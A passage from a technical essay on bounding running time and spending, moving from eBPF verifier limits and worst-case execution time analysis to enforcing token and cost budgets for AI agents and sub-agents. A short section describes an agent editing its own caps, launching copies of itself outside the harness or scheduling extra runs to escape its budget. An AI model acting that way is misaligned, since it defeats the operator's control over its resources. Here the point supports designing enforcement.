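So the verifier rejects a program that would finish in a hundredth of a second and accepts one that runs for hours. Both decisions follow from its rules, which guarantee that a program terminates but not that it does so quickly.

### Estimating the time before the run

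Sahu and Williams extended the verifier to also estimate running time in nanoseconds. They first measured 31 helpers, calling each 1,000 times in ten separate rounds, and recorded the shortest and longest times. The modified verifier adds up these times along every path and reports the totals for the fastest and slowest paths. For `bpf_loop`, it multiplies the time for one pass by the number of passes.

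They tested it on 13 sample programs from the Linux source code, and the measured time was always within the estimated range. The table shows five of these programs and one they wrote to test loops.

| Program | Estimated range (ns) | Measured (ns) | Upper estimate ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracex2 | 48–4,028 | 88 | 46 |
| sockex3 | 86–4,274 | 123 | 35 |
| tracex4 | 48–3,454 | 279 | 12 |
| tracex5 | 48–800 | 123 | 6.5 |
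| trace_event | 171–7,878 | 6,252 | 1.3 |
| Nested loops | 115–180,000,510 | 125,013,362 | 1.4 |

The last program shows why reading the code can be better than testing it. It draws a random 32-bit number and calls a printing helper a million times only if the number is 10 or less, which happens about once in 390 million runs. A tester would almost certainly miss this slow branch, but the verifier follows both branches. Its estimate of 0.18 seconds for the slow branch was 44% above the measured time.

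For most of the other programs, the range is too wide to be very useful. Suppose an operator accepts only programs with an upper estimate of at most 1,000 nanoseconds. Nine of the 13 sample programs ran faster than that when measured, but the operator would accept only two of them. The upper estimates are too high partly because Sahu and Williams timed helpers on a slower type of table than the sample programs use, and they expect better estimates with the right type. For other helpers, the time depends on arguments that the verifier doesn't know in advance.

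The upper estimate is also not a guarantee, because it relies on the longest times measured. Sahu and Williams occasionally saw a helper take 100 to 400 times as long as the longest time they otherwise recorded for it. They suspect that network packets or timers interrupted the processor, and they excluded these cases because the cause was not specific to eBPF. A limit that always holds would have to account for them.

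A program's running time can also depend on other programs. Before a helper changes a shared table, it locks the table, and other programs must wait until the change is complete. When Sahu and Williams ran the update helper on two processors at once, its average time rose to 2.5 times the original and its longest time to about four times. No checker can work out this delay from one program's text, because it depends on how many other programs use the table and how often.

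### Limiting a loop while it runs

Kernel developers have also added checks that work while a program runs. An instruction called `may_goto` lets the kernel force a loop to exit if it runs too long, so the verifier can accept the loop without knowing how many passes it needs. The original version forced the exit after 8,388,608 passes. An empty loop reaches this number in 3 milliseconds, which is too soon for some programs, such as those that wait for a lock by checking it repeatedly.

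In March 2025, a change to the Linux kernel's *bpf* code replaced the fixed limit on loop passes with a time limit of 250 milliseconds, on processors that support it. To save time, the program reads the clock only once every 65,535 passes. An empty loop can make about 590 million passes before it has to stop, and each pass takes 0.42 nanoseconds instead of 0.36. This resembles WebAssembly's epochs more than its fuel, because the number of passes depends on the speed of the machine.

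A loop can overrun this limit if its passes are slow. If each pass takes 10 microseconds, the program first reads the clock at 0.66 seconds, and that reading only starts the timer. It reads the clock again at 1.31 seconds and ends the loop, which has by then run for five times the limit.

Function calls make larger overruns possible because each call starts a new timer. Suppose every pass of an outer loop calls a function whose own loop runs for its full 250 milliseconds. The outer loop makes about 131,000 passes before it checks the clock a second time, and those passes take nine hours. The developers note that a loop can run longer than the limit. They treat a limit on the whole program as a separate problem, to solve once the kernel can cancel running programs.

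### Why killing a program in the kernel is hard

When an ordinary program runs too long, the operating system can kill it, because the kernel keeps a record of the files and memory the program uses and can take them back. An eBPF program, however, runs inside the kernel and may hold one of the kernel's locks. If the kernel stopped the program then, nothing would release the lock, and any other part of the kernel that needed it would wait forever, which could freeze the machine.

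One solution is to keep a record of the resources that eBPF programs hold, too. *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* (Alden, 2025) describes an experimental set of changes by Juntong Deng. Whenever a program takes a lock or another resource, the kernel adds it to a table, so it could release everything in the table if it had to kill the program. This slows every program slightly, including those the kernel never needs to kill. Deng's version did not yet include code to detect and kill slow programs.

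A reader of Alden's article objected that releasing a lock isn't always enough. A program often takes a lock to make several related changes that others should see only once all are complete. If the kernel kills the program halfway and releases the lock, other programs will find half-changed data. Another reader asked whether eBPF programs can change such data directly at all.

Sahu and Williams prefer to let the program finish quickly instead of stopping it where it is. The verifier has already confirmed that every path to the end of the program releases whatever the program holds. Raj Sahu's April 2025 proposal for fast-path termination uses this as follows:

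1. When a program has run for too long, the kernel replaces it with a copy that has the same structure.
2. In the copy, helpers that take a long time or acquire new resources return immediately, and loop helpers stop after the current pass.
3. Helpers that release resources still work normally, so the program releases its locks on the way to its end.

The program must be able to continue when a helper returns without doing its job. Programmers already have to handle failure for most helpers that acquire something. But in 2023 the helper for taking a simple lock could not report failure, so if the copy skipped it, the program would change shared data without holding the lock. The method also can't help if the delay is inside a helper that can't stop early.

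A reviewer on the kernel mailing list (2025) pointed out a way around the time limit. An eBPF program can pass control to another program when it ends, so someone could chain 32 programs that each run until the limit, and the chain would take 32 times as long as the operator allowed. The reviewer also noted that users can attach a second eBPF program to a kernel function that the first one calls. If the second program is slow, it can delay the first while the first is finishing.

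A second reply (2025) was about data. The shortened program still executes its ordinary instructions, including those that write to shared tables. If it calculates a value from the result of a helper that did nothing, it writes a wrong value. The kernel remains safe, but an application that reads the table may act on the wrong number.

In September 2025, Siddharth Chintamaneni submitted a new version of the proposal in four parts, with tests for nested loops. According to Sahu and Chintamaneni, it acts when the kernel's existing detector for stuck processors raises an alarm, which takes about 20 seconds by default. It also needs at least one free processor to do the work. It is unclear whether the kernel's maintainers have adopted the proposal. *Suspending and resuming BPF programs* (2026), a report on a developers' summit that year, still describes eBPF programs as having to run to completion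 in the context where they started. It also covers experimental work by Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi on programs that can pause and continue later.

In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) drop the verifier and use a monitor to limit running time. Programmers write extensions in a safe subset of Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors. A timer on each processor periodically checks how long the current extension has been running. If it has exceeded the limit, the system releases the extension's listed resources and ends it.

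The timer's interval is the same as the limit, so an extension that starts just after one check can run for almost twice the limit before a later check ends it. If the extension is inside a helper when that check happens, Rax waits for the helper to return, since stopping the kernel's own code halfway could damage the kernel's records. The total running time therefore depends on how long helpers can take.

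### Making the verifier accept more programs

Other developers are trying to improve the check made before a program runs. The verifier often rejects safe programs. Jia and colleagues examined 72 code changes that developers of three eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier, and found that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 cases, the program had exceeded one of the verifier's internal limits, and the developers had to split or simplify it. Another system, which speeds up a widely used cache, needed only two programs, but its developers had to write seven.

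Wrongly rejecting a program can do serious harm. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, cite an incident in which the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections.

The paper traces such errors to paths that no run can take. The verifier keeps several records about each register, including a range and a list of known bits. Suppose the bits show that the value is exactly 15, but the range is still 0 to 15. If the verifier looks only at the range when the program tests whether the value is at most 10, it follows a branch the program can never take. Checking that branch uses up part of the million-instruction limit, and the verifier may reject the program for an error on that path. The paper's method tests whether any value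 fits all the records at once and drops the path if none does. It makes verification 1.48% slower on average, and the main Linux kernel already includes one part of it.

Loops are the larger problem. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, presents a way to check all passes of an ordinary loop together. Take this one:

```
i = 0
while i < 1000:
    ...
    i = i + 1
```

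A preliminary analysis finds that `i` increases by one on each pass, so the loop makes (1,000 − 0)/1 = 1,000 passes. The verifier can then check the body with `i` standing for any number from 0 to 999. After the addition, `i` is between 1 and 1,000. A value of 1,000 ends the loop, and the verifier has already covered the values from 1 to 999, so it needs to visit the start of the loop only twice instead of 1,000 times.

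The method has difficulty when another variable changes irregularly. If the loop body also replaces `p` with some complicated function of `p`, the verifier has to follow `p` pass by pass, but it can no longer tell which pass it is on because `i` could be anything in the range. It therefore has to allow for the loop ending after every pass, and check the rest of the program 1,000 times with different values of `p`. Zingerman's current solution is to count down the passes and allow for the loop ending only after the last one. This avoids the extra checks, but the verifier again has to follow the loop pass by pass.

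Zingerman tested the analysis on 6,705 programs, including 382 for which the existing verifier processes more than 10,000 instructions. Among these 382, the work fell by more than half for 89 and by 10% to 50% for another 54, and the largest reduction was 96%. But 38 programs that had passed now failed, five because they reached the million-instruction limit and the other 33 early. Four versions of another program still passed but took about 6 to 12 times as much work. The analysis is unfinished, and it currently assumes without checking that no other instruction overwrites a value the program has temporarily moved to the stack. If one does, the number of passes it calculates may be wrong.

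Faster verification also weakens the link between the verifier's work and the program's running time. If the verifier can check 1,000 passes through a loop in two visits, it can check a trillion the same way, so the million-instruction limit no longer limits how long the program runs. The verifier would need a separate limit on the number of passes. The new analysis already calculates that number, so the verifier could multiply it by the length of the loop's body and reject programs whose total is too high.

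### Worst-case execution time

Engineers who build hard real-time systems need an upper bound on a program's worst-case execution time (WCET), which is the longest the program can take on a particular processor for any permitted input. An estimate that is usually right isn't enough, because software that fires an airbag late has failed even if its answer is correct. Sahu and Williams consider their own problem very similar, because both kinds of program have restricted control flow.

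The usual static method has three parts. First, it finds a maximum number of passes for each loop, either automatically (for example, with a ranking function) or from a programmer's note. Second, it divides the program into basic blocks and uses a detailed model of the processor to calculate each block's maximum time. Third, it finds the combination of blocks that takes the longest.

Yau-Tsun Li and Sharad Malik introduced the standard method for the third part in 1995. Let *cᵢ* be the maximum time for block *i* and *xᵢ* the number of times the block runs. The bound is the largest possible value of

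*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *cₖxₖ*

where every *xᵢ* is a whole number and the numbers fit the structure of the program. Each time the program enters a block it must also leave it, and no loop may exceed its maximum number of passes. This is an integer linear program, for which engineers can use standard solvers.

For example, suppose a controller processes up to 100 sensor readings. Most readings need a simple conversion, but some need a slower correction.

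| Block | Maximum cycles | Times it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 1 |
| Loop test | 5 | *x*₁ |
| Simple conversion | 10 | *x*₂ |
| Correction | 80 | *x*₃ |
| End | 15 | 1 |

A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. The loop makes at most 100 passes, and each pass runs either the conversion or the correction, so *x*₂ + *x*₃ is at most 100. The loop test runs once per pass and once more when the loop ends, so *x*₁ = *x*₂ + *x*₃ + 1. The solver maximizes the total, which is largest when all 100 passes run the correction. The bound is 20 + 505 + 8,000 + 15 = 8,540 cycles.

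If the engineer knows that at most ten readings can need the correction, adding the condition *x*₃ ≤ 10 lowers the bound to 20 + 505 + 900 + 800 + 15 = 2,240 cycles. At 100 million cycles per second, that is 22.4 microseconds instead of 85.4. The program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths through its 100 passes, but the solver doesn't need to list them, because the total depends only on how many times each block runs.

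The bound is too high if the analysis includes paths that can't occur or uses block times that are too long. The margin of up to 34% on the Renesas M32C/85, mentioned in the previous section, may overstate the error, since the true worst case can be longer than any measured run. A margin of a third is acceptable for a controller, but to get it engineers need a processor they can model accurately.

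### Caches, shared chips and accelerators

On most modern processors, how long a block takes depends on what happened before it. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose the correction in the example reads a table, and takes 80 cycles if the table is in the cache but 180 if the table has to come from main memory. If the table stays in the cache after the first correction, only that correction can take the extra 100 cycles, so the actual worst case is 2,340 cycles. But if the analysis can't prove that the table stays there, it has to add 100 cycles to all ten corrections, which gives a bound of 3,240.

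Assuming the slowest case for every block isn't always safe either. Many processors start several instructions at once and reorder them to save time. In 1999, Thomas Lundqvist and Per Stenström showed that on such a processor, finding data in the cache can make the whole program slower than not finding it, because getting the data sooner changes the order in which later instructions run. An analysis for these processors therefore has to cover both cases, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

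When a chip has several cores running different programs, they can delay each other in ways that a program's text doesn't show. The cores usually share a connection to main memory. Suppose a program reads from memory 1,000 times and each read takes 50 cycles, for a total of 50,000 cycles. If eight cores take turns, each read may have to wait for seven others, so the bound for the reads rises to 400,000 cycles. In most runs the other cores will be doing something else much of the time, and the program will finish far sooner. If some cores have priority and nothing limits how often they use the connection, there is no bound for the others. Programs on different cores can also remove each other's data from a shared cache.

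Engineers can reduce these delays by reserving part of the cache for each program, limiting each core's use of memory or turning off all but one core. This makes the bound tighter but leaves part of the hardware unused. Cloud providers instead put many customers' programs on the same machine to keep it busy. Server processors also change their clock speed with temperature and load. If a processor slows from 4 billion cycles per second to 2 billion, even an exact bound in cycles corresponds to twice as many seconds.

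Accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a job needs 5 milliseconds on a GPU that serves four programs in turn, and each of the other three may use it for up to 20 milliseconds. The job could take 65 milliseconds, 13 times as long as it takes alone. This bound holds only if something enforces the 20-millisecond limit on the other programs. Manufacturers publish few details about how GPUs schedule jobs, so engineers often can't build the accurate processor model that WCET analysis needs.

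## What can be bounded in an AI agent before it runs

The time a GPU takes to run a language model depends on what else the GPU is running, but the amount of arithmetic is predictable. Most language models are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed series of layers. Like straight-line code, a transformer has no loop that runs longer for a difficult question, so its work depends only on the length of the text.

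We can calculate that work from the model's architecture. For each token, a transformer with *N* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs about 2*N* operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, adds about 4*Ld* operations for every earlier token, where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For a text of *n* tokens, the total is about 2*Nn* + 2*Ldn*².

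For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a *d* of 8,192, a text of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. A text of 100,000 tokens takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶, which is 18 times as many, because the attention term grows with the square of the length. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the number used is usually fixed, so it can replace N in the formula.

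Companies that sell access to a model often keep these numbers secret and charge by the token, so most operators use the price list as their cost model.

### The length of a reply

The calculation above covers reading a text and choosing the next token. To write a reply, the model repeats the last step for each new token until it produces one that marks the end or the software cuts it off at a set limit. Without that limit, the reply's length may have no bound. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of ending its reply at each token, the average reply has 100 tokens and only about one in 23,000 has more than 1,000, but any length is possible.

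The context window, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes as a hard limit on the input tokens for one call, may not give a useful bound. The model can continue forever if the software drops the oldest tokens as new ones arrive, and if the software stops when the window is full, the bound may be too high. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for the model of that name, so a million-token reply costs $40 to write, while a cap of 1,000 output tokens limits that cost to four cents.

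A certificate can rely on a cap only if the software enforces it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes two settings for its models. The first is a hard cap on the tokens the model generates in each call, which can support a certificate. The second is a budget for a whole task, shown to the model as a countdown, which the model can exceed.

### The loop as a general computer

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that even with a cap on every reply, the loop that calls the model can carry out any computation. A deterministic model that reads a bounded amount of text is only as powerful as a finite automaton. Schuurmans added a memory that can grow, and used Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each step works as follows:

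1. The harness fetches the prompt for the machine's current state and inserts the symbol under the reading head.
2. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. The harness stores these in memory. If the next instruction is "halt", the loop ends. Otherwise it starts again.

There are at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check the model's reply to each one.

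A universal machine can run any program H whose text is on its tape, so a checker that could always tell from the initial memory whether this agent's loop ends would solve the halting problem. The main loop has only about a dozen lines, but even a perfect understanding of the model and the harness would not make the question decidable, because both are the same in every case.

In the 2023 design, the harness does some of the computation by interpreting the model's replies. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed this help in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their software treats the whole text as a queue. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads from the front and adds its output to the end, applying only 2,027 fixed rules. *Neural Paging* (2026) restates the 2023 result for agents with a limited context window and works out how much computation the simulation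 needs.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with finite precision can correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning first. But an agent built from such transformers, a memory (or a queue, in the queue design) and a few simple tools can imitate any Turing machine. If the machine halts after *t* steps, the agent goes round its loop at most *t* + 1 times. Gajser's results about growing limits should therefore carry over to the agent's loop count.

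These proofs assume unlimited memory. With finite memory, the question is decidable only in principle, as it was for the small networks that Bournez and colleagues studied. A cap on the number of loop iterations settles the question and is easy to set.

Some agents don't need the cap. In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, an agent evaluates expressions with up to 30 operators. On each pass through the loop, the model picks an operator and calculates its result, which a tool then puts into the expression. This reduces the number of operators by one, so that number is a ranking function. If the harness accepts only a single number as a result and stops on any other reply, the loop runs at most 30 times. An agent that repairs software usually has no such quantity, because a failed test can add work.

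### A token bound from caps alone

An operator can bound an agent's token use with a few caps, without analysing the model. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* defines a turn as one pass through the agent's loop. Let K be the maximum number of turns, *p* the length of the first prompt, *o* the cap on the model's output in one turn and *r* the cap on what the tools return in one turn. The harness can enforce *r* by cutting off longer replies, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance how much text a web page or database will return.

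Many harnesses send the model the whole conversation again on every turn. The first turn then sends *p* tokens, the second sends up to *p* + *o* + *r*, and turn *j* sends up to *p* + (*j* − 1)(*o* + *r*). Adding up K turns gives

input tokens ≤ K*p* + K(K − 1)/2 · (*o* + *r*)

output tokens ≤ K*o*

With 50 turns, a 2,000-token prompt, and per-turn caps of 1,000 tokens on output and 4,000 on tool results, the agent uses at most 100,000 + 1,225 × 5,000 = 6,225,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A faster mode costs twice as much, and input still cached from an earlier call costs $0.20 per million tokens.

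| Pricing | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, nothing from the cache | $49.80 | $2.00 | $51.80 |
| Fast mode, nothing from the cache | $99.60 | $4.00 | $103.60 |
| Standard, all resent text from the cache | $3.17 | $2.00 | $5.17 |

The last row leaves out any surcharge for storing text in the cache. It is a realistic estimate for an agent that works quickly, but a guarantee has to assume the highest price that can apply, because cached text expires and a slow tool could cause the provider to charge the full price again.

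The bound holds for any model, however it behaves, because it depends only on the caps. A checker can confirm it by reading the harness and the price list. The value of *p* must include the system prompt and tool descriptions, since the harness sends them with every call. If the model asks for three files in one turn, *r* must cover all three. In Anthropic's software, the maximum-turns setting counts only turns that use tools, so an operator should allow one more call for the final answer. After 50 turns with tools, that call could send another 252,000 tokens. If the operator doesn't change the defaults, the software limits neither turns nor spending, so no bound exists.

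The number of tokens counted against a budget can also differ from the number billed. Anthropic's task budgets count each token once, when the model first sees or writes it. In the company's example of a three-turn task, the agent uses 19,000 tokens of its budget. But over the three calls, the harness sends about 20,800 tokens and the model writes 15,000, so almost 36,000 are billed.

Because the harness resends the whole conversation each turn, the bound on input grows with the square of the number of turns. Doubling the turns from 50 to 100 roughly quadruples the bound, to about 25 million tokens. An operator can prevent this growth by also limiting the length of each call. If the harness shortens the conversation whenever it would exceed 50,000 tokens, then 50 turns send at most 2.5 million. If the model writes the summary that replaces the old text, the count must also include the calls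 that produce it.

### Scripts

The token bound does not cover the computing time of the scripts an agent writes, but a time limit on each command bounds that time in advance. With 50 turns, one command per turn and a two-minute limit per command, the scripts run for at most 100 minutes.

Without the limit of one command per turn, the bound would be much higher. If each command request takes at least 20 tokens, an output cap of 1,000 tokens allows up to 50 commands in one turn, which raises the bound to 5,000 minutes, or more than three days. The time limit must also cover any background process that a script leaves running after the command finishes.

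Once a script exists, the harness can apply methods from the earlier sections, such as adding a clock to the script or asking the model for a proof. If a script calls a paid service on another company's machines, the operator needs a separate limit on those calls.

### Sub-agents

An agent that can start other agents can multiply its costs. Suppose every agent may start three sub-agents, down to four levels below the main one. That allows up to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. If each has the caps in the example, each can cost at most $51.80, but together they could cost almost $6,270.

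Many systems limit the number of sub-agents that can be active at once. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, gives a default of six, with only one level below the main agent. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives defaults of five active children per agent and five levels. A full tree of that size has 3,906 agents and could cost about $202,000 with the same caps.

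Even that is not an upper bound, because an agent can start a new child when an old one finishes. An agent that starts one child in each of its 50 turns creates 50 children, even if only one is active at a time. With two levels of such sub-agents, there are 2,551 agents in total. A limit on active agents restricts how fast they can spend money, but not how much they spend overall.

Trees of agents can grow large in practice. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of sub-agents in the company's tests, and sometimes more than a thousand. An operator can bound the total by limiting how many agents the tree may ever contain or by giving them all one shared budget. Anthropic's software counts sub-agents' spending towards the main agent's budget, and Ye and Tan require the budgets an agent hands out to fit within its own.

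### Agents that change themselves

An agent may be able to rewrite its own instructions, tools or harness. The token bound does not depend on the content of the instructions, so the agent can change them freely as long as they stay within *p* tokens. Further training the model does not affect the bound either, because the formula does not include the model's parameters. Switching to a more expensive model does change the bound, because the price changes.

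The bound fails if the agent can change the caps, so the operator has to keep them where the agent can't write, as with a program's step counter. An agent with shell access might also start a second copy of itself outside the harness or schedule a new run every night. Each run could stay within its limits while the total grows without bound. The operator therefore has to attach the budget to something the agent can't duplicate, such as the account that pays for the model.

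### How far the bound is from real use

Suppose an agent with the caps in the example finishes after ten turns, writing 300 tokens and receiving 1,000 from its tools in an average turn. In total, it sends 78,500 input tokens and writes 3,000, which costs about 75 cents without the cache. The bound of $51.80 is 69 times as high. Most of the difference comes from ending early, which avoids the turns with the longest conversations.

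Some tasks need many more tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents based on eight models on 500 software repair tasks, four times each. On average, the task that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. The example's caps limit an agent to 6.3 million tokens in total, so they might have stopped it before it finished that first task.

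Bai and colleagues also found that one run of a task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another, although the longest of the four runs typically used about twice as many as the shortest. When runs vary this much, no single number can be close to the token use of every run, and even the exact maximum for a task would be far above what its shortest runs use.

Lower caps may do less harm than expected. When Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same task, success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often read and edited the same files repeatedly. Some of those runs eventually succeeded, though, so stopping them early could have done harm.

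### Predicting token use

If the worst case is so far from normal use, an operator may prefer a prediction. Bai and colleagues tested whether agents can predict their own token use. Before estimating, the agent could inspect the code and run commands, but not repair anything. The correlation between estimates and actual use was at most 0.39 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), and every model tended to guess too low. Two of the models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task. Experts' ratings of how long a task would take a person were also a weak guide to token use.

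Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, instead trained a small statistical model on records of earlier runs. It describes any series of calls by three numbers: the number of calls *n*, the growth of the conversation *g*, and the cost *b* beyond what *n* calls with the starting conversation would cost. If series A comes before series B, the combined extra cost is

*b*(A) + *b*(B) + *n*(B) · *g*(A)

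The last term is there because every call in B resends the text that A added. In the 50-turn example, each turn at its caps has *n* = 1, *g* = 5,000 and *b* = 1,000. Two turns together use 1,000 + 1,000 + 5,000 = 7,000 extra tokens. Combining all 50 turns this way gives the same total as the formula above. Ouyang and colleagues replace the caps with predicted values, so their result is an estimate rather than a bound.

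For software repair with GPT-5.4, the method's predictions of token use before the run were off by an average of 144,000 tokens, against 152,000 when the agent predicted its own use. With updates after each call, the error fell to 80,000, against 115,000 for the best of the other methods. Across all tasks and models tested, the method's predictions before the run were on average 2.2% worse than those of the best alternative. Almost all of the improvement came from information that appears only during the run.

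The method also gives a range that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time. On tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, the range given before a run started contained only 82% of the results, even though it was 752,500 tokens wide on average. The agent's own ranges contained 53%. When the method updated its range after each call, the range contained 91%.

A prediction can't certify that a run will stay within budget, because even a range that is right 90% of the time misses one run in ten, and that percentage applies only to tasks like those in the records. When Ouyang and colleagues applied their method to a new kind of task without retraining, its errors after each call were 47% larger than those of the agent's own predictions. With 20 examples of the new kind, its errors were 15% smaller than the agent's. A corrupted ledger entry or a web page designed to keep an agent busy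 may be unlike anything in the records.

Predictions are still useful for choosing a cap. Anthropic recommends measuring token use on a representative sample of tasks and starting with a task budget that covers 99% of them. An operator could set an enforced cap the same way and expect it to interrupt about one ordinary task in a hundred. Ouyang and colleagues used their predictions to decide when to stop recorded runs. Stopping runs this way used 21.3% fewer tokens than fixed budgets that let the same share of runs finish, although they did not measure whether those runs had solved their tasks.

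### When it is worth analysing generated code

A time limit on each command keeps a harness within its budget without any analysis of scripts, but analysis can still save time. Suppose the agent runs the customer script on a file of a million entries. The script would make about 500 billion comparisons, which would take almost 14 hours at 100 nanoseconds each. A checker that recognises the two nested loops can reject the script at once instead of letting it run until the two-minute limit. It can also report the reason, which gives the model a better chance of fixing the problem on the next turn than a timeout message would.

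An estimate also helps with scheduling. If a two-second script waits behind the 80-second run on 40,000 entries, the script finishes after 82 seconds. Running the script first lets it finish after 2 seconds and delays the end of the longer run from 80 seconds to 82.

The harness can also use an estimate to set the time limit. If the same run needs 160 seconds on a slower machine, the harness could allow 200 seconds instead of the usual 120. For a script that should finish in one second, a five-second limit would catch a hang much sooner.

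A checker used alongside a time limit does not have to be sound. If it wrongly accepts a slow script, the limit still stops the script, and the loss is at most the time allowed. If it wrongly rejects a script, the agent needs another turn, which late in a long run means resending more than 200,000 tokens. The checker should therefore reject a script only with fairly high confidence that the script is too slow. The harness can skip the analysis for the many scripts that finish within seconds or spend most of their time waiting for a network.

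## Enforcing the budget while the agent runs

A time limit on each script doesn't restrict what the agent spends on model calls, so the whole run needs a limit too. Whether the agent can exceed that limit depends on when the harness checks it.

Suppose twenty sub-agents share a budget of $100, and each call to the model can cost up to $0.90. (At Claude Fable 5.2's standard prices, this is the maximum for a call with 50,000 input tokens and a cap of 12,500 output tokens.) The simplest enforcer adds up the cost of finished calls and rejects new ones once the total reaches $100. If the total is $99.99 when all twenty sub-agents request a call, the enforcer allows every call, and the total can reach $117.99.

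### Reserving the worst case

The enforcer can prevent this by setting money aside before each call. It keeps a ledger with two numbers: S, the cost of all finished calls, and R, the combined maximum cost of all calls still running. If the budget is B and a call can cost at most *m*, the enforcer works as follows:

1. If S + R + *m* is at most B, it adds *m* to R and starts the call. Otherwise, the call has to wait.
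2. When the call finishes at an actual cost of *c*, the enforcer subtracts *m* from R and adds *c* to S.

S + R never exceeds B because it starts at zero, step 1 never raises it above B, and step 2 changes it by *c* − *m*, which is never positive. The money spent at any moment, including on unfinished calls, is at most S + R, so it never exceeds B either.

With $98.50 spent and no calls running, one of the twenty calls can start, which brings S + R to $99.40. A second call would bring the total to $100.30, so it has to wait. If the first call costs only $0.30, S becomes $98.80 and the next call can start.

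An operator could also keep the simpler rule and lower its limit to $82, since twenty calls can add at most $18. The total would then stay below $100, but the enforcer might stop the agents with $18 unspent. With reservations, the enforcer permanently rejects calls only when less than $0.90 is left.

A similar rule works for time. If a run is limited to an hour and each command to two minutes, the harness starts no command after the 58th minute.

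### What the guarantee depends on

Like the token bound in the previous section, this proof doesn't depend on what the agent does. But it requires showing, before the run, that every call has a known maximum cost. That maximum follows from the price list and the harness, which can measure the text it is about to send and sets the cap on the reply.

Every paid call also has to go through the enforcer. Step 1 has to be indivisible, because two sub-agents could otherwise both read the ledger before either changed it, and both might claim the same money.

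In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) also assumes that the harness never underestimates the number of input tokens, that the provider respects the output cap and reports usage correctly, and that prices don't change during the run. Khan warns that reasoning models can violate the assumption about the output cap, because providers may bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap doesn't cover. The operator then needs to set a separate limit on reasoning with the provider.

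If a connection breaks during a reply, the harness may never receive the final token count, so the safe choice is to count the whole reservation as used.

### Testing the two rules

Khan tested six enforcement methods on a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly, with a spending limit of two cents. Three methods, built into the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns. Two others added up costs after each call. All five exceeded the spending limit in every one of 30 runs. The sixth, Khan's own library, reserves the maximum cost in advance and never exceeded the limit.

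Khan had turned off the model's random choices, so the 30 runs were almost identical and provide little more evidence than one run. In 160 further runs with varying amounts of randomness, the library never exceeded its limit. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter that made the same reservations worked just as well.

Mistakes are easier to make when several agents share a budget. In another experiment, three sub-agents shared 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. In the careless version, each sub-agent checked the remaining budget, waited for the model's reply and only then recorded the cost. All three passed the check before any of them had recorded anything, and together they spent 69 units. Khan compared this with safer methods that reserved 31 units for each call:

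| Method | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record the cost afterwards | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Reserve from a shared budget | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Give each sub-agent a third of the budget | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Give each sub-agent a third of the budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

Two calls would have used 46 units, but only one reservation of 31 fit in the shared budget of 60. Splitting the same budget left each sub-agent with 20 units, too few for any call.

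High estimates therefore reduce how much work an agent can do. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Counting tokens exactly before each call lowered this to 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added roughly one to two seconds per call. In a test with 40 small tasks and a five-cent limit, the library reserved about one cent for each task, but each cost about 0.2 cents. It allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only about four cents.

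Khan's library also uses a checker, the Rust compiler, to catch a harness that carelessly gives the same budget to two sub-agents. The compiler can reject programs that copy certain values, and the library makes budgets one of those values, so such a harness doesn't compile.

### Delegated budgets and Agent Contracts

An agent can safely pass part of its budget to a sub-agent if its ledger counts that part as reserved. Suppose the main agent has $100 and gives $30 to each of three sub-agents. If each spends $12, the $54 they didn't spend returns to the main agent. A sub-agent can divide its $30 in the same way, so the whole tree of agents stays within $100 however many it contains.

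Ye and Tan's framework, Agent Contracts, requires that the budgets an agent delegates add up to no more than its own. They suggest keeping back 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. Sub-agents can instead share one budget, which wastes less money but lets one of them use most of it. When four sub-agents shared five cents in one of Khan's tests, one made 11 calls and another made two.

A contract in Ye and Tan's framework has seven parts:

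1. The input the agent receives, such as a code repository and the number of a proposed change.
2. The form and minimum quality of the output.
3. The tools and skills the agent may use.
4. Limits on resources such as tokens, calls, web searches and money.
5. A starting time and a maximum duration.
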